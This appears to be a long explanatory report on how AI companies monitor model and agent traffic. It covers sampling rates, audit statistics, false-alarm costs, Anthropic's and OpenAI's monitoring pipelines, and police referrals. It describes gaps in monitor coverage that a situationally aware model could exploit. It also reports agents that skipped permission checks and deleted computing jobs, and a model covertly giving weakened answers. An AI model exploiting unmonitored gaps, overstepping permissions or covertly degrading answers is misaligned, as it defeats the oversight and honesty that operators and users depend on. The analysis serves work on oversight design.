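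OpenAI hasn't published detection rates for the layers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the recall of the whole cascade. It reports that reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. According to Diario TI, part of that advantage came from instructions OpenAI had tuned for Sol, so the comparison doesn't show how many fewer cases a company would catch if it chose another reviewer and tuned the instructions for it.

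Customers get a reduced version that monitors tool use by models that have reached the critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework. When it flags a case, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. These measures work if an agent is acting against its user's wishes, but a user who told the agent to break into something can ignore the warning, and flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers.

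For developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, this monitoring covers requests that use tools through the Responses API, but no requests through Chat Completions. OpenAI also honours its zero-retention contracts, which can leave the later layers with less of the conversation to examine.

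## How much traffic to sample and what the samples show

A company that can't afford to run its best monitor on all its traffic can run it on a random sample. It may want to catch individual cases, so that somebody can suspend the user or fix the model. It may also want to estimate how common a kind of harm is, including the cases its cheaper monitors miss. A 1% sample of 10 million conversations gives a fairly precise estimate of how many contain medical questions, but it leaves out about 99% of requests from fraudsters.

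### Catching campaigns and missing single events

Let s be the sampling rate, meaning the share of interactions that the monitor checks, and r its recall on those. The company catches a harmful interaction only if it falls in the sample and the monitor flags it, which has a probability of s × r. The chance that it escapes is 1 − s·r. If there are k harmful interactions and their fates are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − s·r)ᵏ, so

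chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s·r)ᵏ

The next table gives this chance for a monitor with 80% recall.

| Harmful interactions | 1% sampled | 10% sampled | 50% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 8% | 40% |
| 5 | 4% | 34% | 92% |
| 50 | 33% | 98.5% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A company that samples 10% of its traffic will probably miss someone who asks for one fake bank message, but it will almost certainly catch a gang that asks for fifty. After one catch, staff can read the rest of the account's history. However, the first catch comes, on average, at the 12th or 13th request, and by then the gang already has about a dozen messages it can send.

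These figures assume that each attempt has an independent chance of being sampled and recognised. If the company instead checks everything in a random 10% of accounts, a gang with one account has a 90% chance of never being checked, however many requests it makes. Sampling conversations at random avoids this problem. A monitor can also miss the same trick every time. If it always recognises 80% of tricks and never recognises the other 20%, the chance of catching a gang that repeats one trick fifty times falls from 98.5% to about 80%, and more sampling cannot raise it above 80%.

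With agents, a monitor can cover more steps than it samples, because it can read the earlier steps of a session along with the sampled one. At a sampling rate of 25%, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading an action that is followed by nine more steps, since sampling the action or any of the later steps would include it. For the last action in the session, the chance is only 25%. The monitor may also read a harmful action in a long session but fail to flag it. In tests that Anthropic published in April 2026, recall on a set of difficult transcripts was 87%, but it fell to 32% when each transcript had 200,000 tokens of harmless text on either side. Anthropic considers that test less representative of its own system, which runs the monitor many times in one session.

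Sampling is a good defence against a misbehaving model only if the model misbehaves repeatedly. Anthropic argued in the same document that Claude Mythos Preview, if it ever tried to sabotage the company's work, would probably try more than once. Suppose the model attacks with the same probability p at each of n opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when p is 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% for large n. In the other 63% of cases, the model never attacks or attacks at least twice.

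The arithmetic is right, but more than half of that 63% are cases with no attack. Among models that attack at this rate, about 58% attack just once. Repeated attacks are more likely than a single attack only when the expected number of attacks is above about 1.3. Even if a model attacked twice, a company that sampled 10% of traffic and had 80% recall would have only a 15% chance of catching at least one attack.

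### Auditing the traffic that nobody flagged

A random sample can also show how much a monitor misses. In OpenAI's cascade for agents, a language model reviews a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. If the model found three cases of misbehaviour in that sample (an invented figure), the best estimate would be 60 misses in all the unflagged traffic, because each case found would stand for 20.

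Luck has a large effect on a count as small as three. At 95% confidence, three finds are compatible with a long-run average between about 0.6 and 8.8, and dividing by 5% gives roughly 12 to 175 misses. If the probes had correctly flagged 300 cases in the same period, their recall would be about 83%, but could be as low as 63% or as high as 96%.

A larger audit narrows the range only slowly. With a 20% audit, the reviewer would expect to find 12 of the 60 misses, and the range would still run from about 31 to 105. By the rule of three, a 5% audit that finds nothing is still compatible with up to 60 misses. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every case it reads. If it recognises only 80% of them, three finds in a 5% audit imply 75 misses.

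OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents checked tens of millions of sessions in five months, and no real session reached the highest severity level, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If there were 20 million sessions and the monitor catches every case this severe, the true rate is probably below 1 in 7 million. If it catches only a tenth of them, the limit is about 1 in 700,000. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, but many came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's own staff deliberately provoke misbehaviour, so that number doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

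People can't carry out such an audit by themselves when harm is rare. In the earlier example, a service has 10 million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The unflagged traffic contains 100 harmful conversations among 9.9 million, so a 5% audit covers about 495,000 conversations to find about five harmful ones. A language-model judge has to read the sample first. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless conversations, people still have to read about 1,000 to confirm four or five harmful ones.

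### Sampling suspicious traffic more heavily

Most of the 100 missed conversations probably scored just below the monitor's threshold, so a company can find more of them by looking there. Suppose 80 of them are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores, and the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 9.8 million. If the company picks 50,000 conversations at random from all unflagged traffic, it will find on average one missed case in every two audits. If it instead checks 40,000 high-scoring conversations and 10,000 others, it will find about 32 in each audit.

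This sample no longer resembles the traffic, so the company has to weight each harmful conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated number of harmful conversations = sum of 1 / (chance of selection) for each one found

A high-scoring conversation had a 40% chance of selection, so each harmful one found counts as 2.5 conversations, and 32 finds give an estimate of 80. A low-scoring conversation had a chance of about 0.1%, so each harmful one found counts as 980. In 98% of audits, the low-scoring sample contains no harmful conversations and the estimate is around 80, when the true number is 100. In nearly all the others, it contains one and the estimate is about 1,060. Over many audits the estimates average to the true number, but a single audit gives a figure that is either a little too low or about ten times too high.

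Even if reviewers find nothing harmful in the 10,000 low-scoring conversations they check, the low-scoring group as a whole could still contain nearly 3,000 harmful ones. A company that wants to catch as many cases as possible should mostly review high-scoring conversations. To learn what its monitor misses entirely, it has to check many more of the conversations that look harmless. Every conversation needs some chance of being selected, because weighting can't correct for traffic that the company never samples.

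### Correcting an estimate for false positives

If nobody checks the monitor's flags by hand, the company has to correct its estimate with the Rogan–Gladen formula described earlier:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With a recall of 90%, an error in the false-positive rate changes the estimated prevalence by slightly more than the error itself, because the calculation divides by about 0.9. An uncertainty of 0.02 percentage points in the false-positive rate is harmless if prevalence is 1%, but if prevalence is 0.01%, it is twice the quantity the company wants to measure.

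Even a test on 100,000 harmless conversations leaves a monitor's false-positive rate uncertain. If the monitor raises 100 false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.08% to 0.12%. In the earlier example, where the monitor flagged 0.109% of traffic and the true prevalence was 0.01%, the formula could then give a prevalence anywhere from below zero to 0.03%. To estimate prevalence to within 50% of its true value, the company would need about 1.9 million harmless test conversations.

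The company can get a much better estimate by reading some of the flags. Among 10 million live conversations, this monitor would flag about 10,900. If staff read a random 1,000 of those and found 83 correct, roughly 900 of all the flags would be correct, and dividing by the recall of 90% gives 1,000 harmful conversations, with a 95% range of about 800 to 1,200. The estimate no longer depends on the false-positive rate, because staff have identified the false positives in the sample, but the company still needs a reliable figure for recall.

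### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives unusually specific figures for the monitoring of its own employees' AI use. A supervisor model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Anthropic's programming agent produced for more than 90% of employees, and it flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common kinds of false positive, software summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags. Anthropic reported that neither the supervisor nor its employees had found any action that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage it worries about. It had tested the supervisor on simulated attacks, but had not tested the second model.

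By April, Anthropic was running two monitors. One reads only what the model writes at a single step, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompt. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the sampling rates from the company's August report, which are nearly the same as those in April.

| Traffic from most internal users | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
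| Steps with written reasoning, in the most common agent software | The model's output | All |
| Other steps with written reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| Tool calls with possible real consequences, in the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

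The monitor that reads prompts also checks everything the other monitor flags. Researchers then read about 50 sessions a week. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the prompt-reading monitor reads roughly half of the text in the most common agent software at some point. This share is more than 25% because the monitor also reads earlier steps.

Anthropic's April document gives flag rates but not a weekly number of flags. The output monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it checked, and the prompt-reading monitor flagged 1%. A filter removed 95% of the prompt-reading monitor's flags, and about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. The filter also removed real problems. Anthropic describes two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because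 the filter prioritized sabotage. According to thezvi, in August the filter cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also removed most of the true positives.

The r in the detection formula must therefore be the recall of the whole pipeline. If a company samples 25% of actions, its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones in that sample, and its filter keeps half of those, the chance that a given harmful action reaches a human reviewer is about 11%.

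The lowest sampling rates also apply to work that can be dangerous. All the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would have a 2% chance of catching at least one of ten such events, and it would take about 350 events to raise that chance to 50%. If the monitor caught one event, the estimated total would be 500, with a 95% range from about 13 to 2,800. Anthropic wrote in April that this monitoring didn't cover most of its evaluations, so the actual sampling rate may have been zero for some of the tests involved.

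In another case the sampling rate was certainly zero, because Anthropic didn't log an employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helpers that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

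thezvi objects to leaving out whole categories of traffic, such as steps without tool calls, and proposes giving every output a small random chance of review. The 0.02% sample of all traffic does roughly that, but it would take about 3,500 harmful events to give a perfect monitor an even chance of catching one. It would still have some value, because a model couldn't be sure that any step was safe from review. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could predict some of the gaps. The detection formula would then no longer apply, since the model could do harm only where the sampling rate is zero. In April the company thought this unlikely, and treated the gaps as a fixed loss of recall. On August 31 it announced in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended the monitoring to most other internal work with agents based on its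 most advanced models.

### The scan of 133 million contractor chats

Anthropic's August report also revealed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags. Comparing the number of conversations on the platforms with the number the classifiers scored would probably have exposed the problem much sooner.

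Anthropic still had the transcripts and searched all of them afterwards, using Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes. Dividing 1,197 by the 133 million exchanges would not give a flag rate, because one transcript can contain many exchanges.

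Checking everything removes sampling uncertainty, but the monitor can still miss harmful transcripts. Suppose Sonnet 5 had a recall of only 50% and its misses were independent. If there were five harmful transcripts, it would have had a 3% chance of missing them all. That is fairly reassuring about blunt requests for help with a weapon, but less so about requests split into innocent-looking parts, which the model might miss every time. It is also less reassuring about harmless-looking questions that got dangerous answers, because the model read only the human side of the conversation.

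The transcripts that Anthropic set aside as red-teaming are a bigger weakness. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admits in a footnote that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Staff read a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. If the sample came from the 378 flagged ones and none was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. Reading more might not reveal an attacker, because an attacker in that job would type much the same requests as an honest colleague.

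Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Audits and scans find harm that has already happened. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict harm that would appear only after a company released a model to far more users than it had in testing. Their method relies on variation in how a language model answers the same request, since a request that it refuses 999 times may succeed the next time. They measured the chance that a request produces the harmful behaviour, which they call the request's elicitation probability, and this shows which requests came close to succeeding.

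To make a forecast, the researchers take the ten test requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) is the score that only one request in n exceeds, and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the line indicates how risky the worst request is likely to be among many more requests than anyone has tested. The line's shape comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples.

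Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 a probability of 1 in 10³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, to 2.25 and then to 1.69. The riskiest request in 100,000 would therefore elicit the behaviour about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 500,000, and compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The next table gives their average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

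| Forecast | Typical error, straight line | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test requests | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

A minority of very bad forecasts causes much of the factor-of-50 error, since 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten. The straight line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they suggest that an unsafe release is safe.

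For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes far less computation than generating many answers. In a more realistic test, they had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each request 100 to 500 times and counted the answers that contained a telltale word. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but elicitation probabilities were much higher in this test, which leaves less room for large proportional errors. A telltale word can also appear in a harmless answer.

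Jones and colleagues also forecast misbehaviour by the model. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of how many sets of instructions would lead to a bad choice were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the bell curve. However, a model's multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

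The method assumes that the test requests come from the same source as later ones, so its forecasts don't account for new jailbreaks. The tests also extended the forecasts by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion live ones takes six. Jones and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, updating the forecasts during deployment with requests from live traffic, so that a company could estimate how much longer it can run a model at low risk. Answering 1,000 sampled requests 100 times each would take 100,000 extra responses for every forecast, although the company could stop early on requests that are clearly not among the riskiest.

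## What false alarms cost, and when to alert a person

When a monitor wrongly flags an interaction, the burden falls on either users or reviewers. Users bear it when the company refuses a harmless request, passes it to a weaker model, suspends an account or reports someone to the police. Reviewers spend time and attention on the flag even if the user never hears of it. The company can often shift the burden from one group to the other. Automatically blocking every flagged request spares reviewers the work but denies harmless users their answers, whereas most of those users would notice nothing if reviewers checked each flag first.

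### The reviewers' time

The monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raised about 100,000 flags on 10 million conversations, and 900 of them were correct. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, the total is

100,000 × 3 minutes = 300,000 minutes = 5,000 hours

If the flags arrive every week and each reviewer can read for 30 hours a week, the company needs 167 reviewers. They spend more than five and a half hours reading for each harmful conversation they find. The cascade described earlier flagged 855 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, which reviewers could read in 93 hours. It misses 45 more harmful conversations but cuts the reading by 98%.

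Total review time depends as much on the average of three minutes per flag as on the number of flags. A reviewer can judge a blunt request for ransomware in seconds, but may need an hour to work out what an agent did in a 500-step session. If 5% of the flags took an hour each and the rest took three minutes, the total would rise from 5,000 hours to 9,750.

Besides taking reviewers' time, review lets a stranger read what users thought was private. Business Today mentions contractors who rated the output of Microsoft Copilot's image editor and could see users' prompts and uploaded photos. Some of the material was sexual or disturbing, so the work can be unpleasant for reviewers too.

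### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding. Hospitals have measured this alert fatigue. Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors raised more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, and staff heard 187 per bed each day. The researchers checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

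People also tend to respond less readily to alerts when they get many of them. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital and found that the more alarms needing no action a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software showed them reminders about patients. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in a visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

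These were observational studies, so busy shifts or difficult patients may explain part of the effect. Nurses also have to leave other work to answer an alarm, whereas reading flags is a safety reviewer's whole job. The percentages therefore don't apply to AI companies. But fewer than 1% of the flags in the example above were correct, a lower rate than for the nurses' alarms, so there is little reason to expect reviewers to be unaffected.

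Lowering a monitor's alert threshold can mean that reviewers find fewer harmful conversations, because they tire when they have more false alarms to read. Suppose a low threshold flags 100,000 conversations, of which 900 are harmful, and tired reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful ones. A higher threshold flags 10,000, of which 800 are harmful, and more attentive reviewers recognise 90%. With the higher threshold, reviewers find 720 harmful conversations instead of 630 and read a tenth as many conversations.

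### How sure a company should be before it acts

Let p be the probability that a flagged interaction is harmful. C_FP is the cost of acting on a harmless interaction (a false positive), and C_FN is the cost of leaving a harmful one alone (a false negative). If the company acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

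Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the company should act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should act only when harm is more likely than not. If a missed case is 99 times as bad, the company should act whenever the probability of harm is above 1%.

To turn a monitor's score into a probability, the company has to check how many earlier conversations with that score turned out to be harmful. The man who asked for the bank message got a score of 8 out of 10. If 2 in 100 earlier conversations with that score were harmful, p is 2%, not 80%. The company has to repeat this check from time to time, because if fraud becomes half as common and nothing else changes, a score of 8 means only about 1%.

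C_FN should include only the harm that acting would prevent. Blocking a fraudster's request prevents fairly little, because he can write the message himself. But a reviewer who reads further may close his account before he sends 5,000 texts. The next table applies the rule to his request, using invented costs.

| Response | Cost if he is honest | Harm prevented if he is a fraudster | Act if p is above |
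|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag silently | $0.01 | $50 | 0.02% |
| Have a reviewer read the conversation | $2 | $400 | 0.5% |
| Block the message | $5 | $100 | 4.8% |
| Report him to the police | $20,000 | $5,000 | 80% |

When p is 2%, the company should log the flag and have somebody read the conversation, but it should not block the message or call the police. After reading his questions about changing phone numbers and forwarding card details, the reviewer might raise p to 90%, which is above every threshold in the table. Reviewing first therefore lets a company limit drastic action to a few cases instead of taking it in every doubtful one.

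The same 2% chance would justify a block if the topic were more dangerous. Suppose a block costs a harmless user $5 and would prevent $10 million of harm if the user were building a biological weapon. The threshold for blocking then falls to about a 1 in 2 million chance, so the company should block almost anything that looks related to biological weapons.

That conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic, because no company can measure a probability of 1 in 2 million from past cases, and the $5 may be far too low. A biologist who loses access to the best model for a year loses much more, and so may the patients who would have benefited from her research. The rule is most useful for showing how a company weighs false alarms against missed cases. A company that acts only above a probability of 50% treats the two as equally bad, while one that acts above 10% treats a missed case as nine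 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Choosing what reviewers read

When reviewers can't read every flag, sorting flags by score puts the most obvious cases first, which are not necessarily the most important. A better order takes account of how much harm a review could prevent and how long it takes:

priority = p × preventable harm / minutes of review

| Flag | p | Preventable harm | Minutes | Priority |
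|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive message to the chatbot | 90% | $1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Request for a fake bank message | 2% | $400 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Possible plan to attack a school | 0.1% | $10 million | 20 | 500 |

Sorting by probability alone would reverse this order. The dollar figures don't need to be precise, since even three or four severity classes would put the possible attack first. The preventable harm can also fall to zero while a flag waits. For example, if somebody threatens to do something tomorrow, a review in two days can't prevent it.

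Merging duplicates saves reviewers from judging the same thing repeatedly. In the study of people who mistreat chatbots, 37.4% of flagged messages were exact copies of earlier ones. If the same share of the 100,000 flags were copies, merging them would save 1,870 of the 5,000 hours. It would also remove the repeats that seem to wear people down most, judging by the clinicians' response to reminders.

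The merged alert should still show how many accounts sent the text, because 300 new accounts with the same message may belong to one gang. Reviewers shouldn't automatically apply a decision about one account to the others, because a fraud-prevention trainer may have copied the same bank message as a fraudster.

Many teams will have a fixed number of hours for review. With 200 hours a week, a team can read 4,000 of the 100,000 flags. Reading in random order, it would find about 36 of the 900 harmful conversations. If the ranking put 540 of the 900 among the first 4,000, the team would find all 540, and 13.5% of what it read would be harmful.

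A fixed budget limits how many flagged conversations reviewers can read, so the cut-off for review may differ from the point at which a review is worthwhile. If conversations just below the cut-off have a 2% chance of being harmful and a review is worthwhile above 0.5%, the company is saving money on reviewers by exposing people to harm, and should hire more. The cut-off also changes with traffic, so a conversation that reviewers would read in a quiet week may go unread in a busy one. A company should therefore guarantee a review for the most serious kinds of threat, however busy reviewers are.

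### The false alarms of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it deliberately chose a low threshold for blocking. Anthropic said the model's classifiers sent requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of those requests would be harmless.

The 5% includes correct detections, so it is not a false-positive rate, but correct detections were probably a small part of it. For example, if 4% of sessions triggered the classifiers and 1 in 10,000 involved a real attacker (both figures are invented), at most 1 in 400 of the sessions that triggered them would be an attacker's.

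An average also hides how much the effect on users varied. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* charts how often Fable 5 handed test questions to the weaker model. The rate varied widely between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. Someone who used the model for poetry might never have seen a fallback, but a biologist would have seen one on almost every request.

Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal. That argument applies to its apps, which switch to Opus 4.8 automatically and notify the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), requests from developers who connect their own software to Claude through the Messages API fail by default, with a stated reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback. The same false alarm could therefore give one person a slightly worse answer and stop another person's program.

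Anthropic accepted the errors mainly because it estimated that making the classifiers more precise before the launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, because a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Fable 5 hadn't come out. The defence becomes weaker the longer the restrictions last and the more her competitors can do with models she can't use.

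Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives another reason for false alarms, which is that the classifiers also block probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Many jailbreaks get past a classifier only slightly, so the attacker gets into that margin but doesn't reach the dangerous material. The margin made the classifier harder to defeat but caused some of the false alarms.

The loudest protests were about a safeguard that users couldn't see. When Fable 5 detected work on advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the objections. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling" and anti-science.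 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for research that it was preventing others from doing.

Howard's objection concerns whom the company wants to restrict, so it would stand even if the classifier never made a mistake. Secrecy is a problem specifically for false alarms, because a user who sees a refusal can complain or try another model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may rely on it. The company also hears about fewer of its errors, so its estimate of how rare they are is harder to check.

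Anthropic apologised within two days and made the safeguard visible, with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged requests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it had first hidden the safeguard so that it could be narrow and raise very few false alarms. It said a visible safeguard has to be broader because attackers can probe it. Its spokesperson warned that users might now see more false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether.

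Soon afterwards Anthropic tightened another classifier. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. When it returned on July 1, a new classifier blocked the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

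By Anthropic's own account, this prevented little harm. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company was also trying to satisfy the government and get its product back, and a calculation based only on harm to the public would leave out those benefits.

On August 7 Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, and most of the drop was on everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Anthropic said the new version still generally detected dangerous requests but did not publish its recall, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses more of them than the old one did.

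Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked on Fable 5, but Claude Opus 5 now answers them. Anthropic classes this work as dual-use, meaning it could help both medicine and weapons, and wants the classifier to block it. So when a vaccine researcher loses Fable 5's help, Anthropic doesn't count that as a false positive, even though she has done nothing wrong. It could reduce its false-positive rate to zero and still turn every virologist away. Anthropic's solution is to verify these researchers' identities and give them separate access, which raises p for the users who remain unverified and means that blocking them does less harm.

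The threshold also depends on what the model can do. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 hands over cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5, and that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. If a model is less useful to hackers, a missed request does less damage, so the company can block fewer requests.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Calling the police is the most serious thing a company can do about a flag, and lives can be ruined both by calling them needlessly and by failing to call them when there is a real threat. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, including five pupils, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. It closed the account but did not alert the police, and the shooter went on using ChatGPT through a second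 account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not contacting the police.

On September 21 the province and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers considered the shooter a credible risk and recommended a referral to the authorities. It also alleges that the company's leaders refused because the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for threats that were "credible and imminent". OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint when the article appeared.

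Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a Canadian Press report, quotes the province's claim that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know this, because in June 2025, eight months before the attack, the police might have found nothing they could act on, or they might have found a teenager with guns and intervened.

If the allegations are true, the monitor and the reviewers worked as they should have, and the failure was in the threshold for a referral. A requirement that the threat be imminent excludes anyone who is still months away from acting, however likely the attack is. The cost rule makes that requirement hard to defend. Suppose an unnecessary police visit is a thousandth as bad as a mass shooting, and a call about someone who is planning one has a 10% chance of preventing it. Such a call prevents, on average, 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary visit causes,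 so the company should call whenever the probability that the person is planning an attack is above about 1%.

At exactly 1%, however, the police would visit 99 people who were never going to attack anyone for each one who was, and would prevent only one shooting per 1,000 visits. Some of the 99 would be novelists, and others would be in distress and might stop confiding in anyone. Police who received hundreds of such reports might start to ignore them, as nurses do with alarms. Nobody can calculate p without knowing how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025, which can't be worked out from the one case that ended in a massacre.

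Closing an account stops the conversation in it, but also removes the company's best way to monitor someone it has just judged dangerous. An easier improvement would have been to link the user's second account to the first, so that OpenAI's reviewers could have seen whether the conversations were becoming more specific. This would have required OpenAI to keep identifying information about the user, which would have reduced the user's privacy.

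### The Florida arrest

Anthropic contacted the authorities about a woman in Lee County, Florida. According to the arrest report, which the local station WINK News obtained, she wrote to Claude on September 26, 2026 that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. Investigators say a message the next day mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation. Business Today reports that a human reviewer judged the threat credible and informed the police, who detained the woman at home without incident.

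Tom's Hardware checked the court records for *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* and found a felony charge dated September 30, accusing a Florida woman of making a written threat of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem* reports that she told investigators she used Claude as a kind of diary and had not intended an attack. A court will decide whether she is guilty.

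The law covers threats sent or posted in a way that lets another person view them. Her lawyers could argue that a diary is not meant for readers, while prosecutors could point out that a reviewer did read it. The court will decide whether she made an illegal threat, not whether she would have carried it out. A company that counts every charge as a correct referral would therefore overestimate how well it predicts violence.

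In another recent case, a Claude user threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in August and claimed to have bought a rifle. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police, who neither arrested nor charged the user. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he spoke to ChatGPT in March about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation. His conviction, like the charge in Lee County, concerns a threat.

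Three cases from the news can't show how often referrals are right, because journalists hear mainly about arrests and disasters. Anthropic publishes the number of emergency requests it receives from the police, which was zero in the second half of 2025, but Tom's Hardware notes that this count excludes referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative. Outsiders could estimate the precision of those referrals only if Anthropic published how many it makes and what the police found in each case.

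### What happened when schools monitored pupils

Some of the missing numbers come from American schools, where many districts monitor what pupils write on school accounts and devices, including emails, chats and searches. Wilkins, in *AI Surveillance Systems Are Causing a Staggering Number of Wrongful Arrests*, cites figures from the *Milwaukee Independent* on the monitoring tool Gaggle. In Lawrence, Kansas, it flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and two-thirds of them turned out not to be problems.

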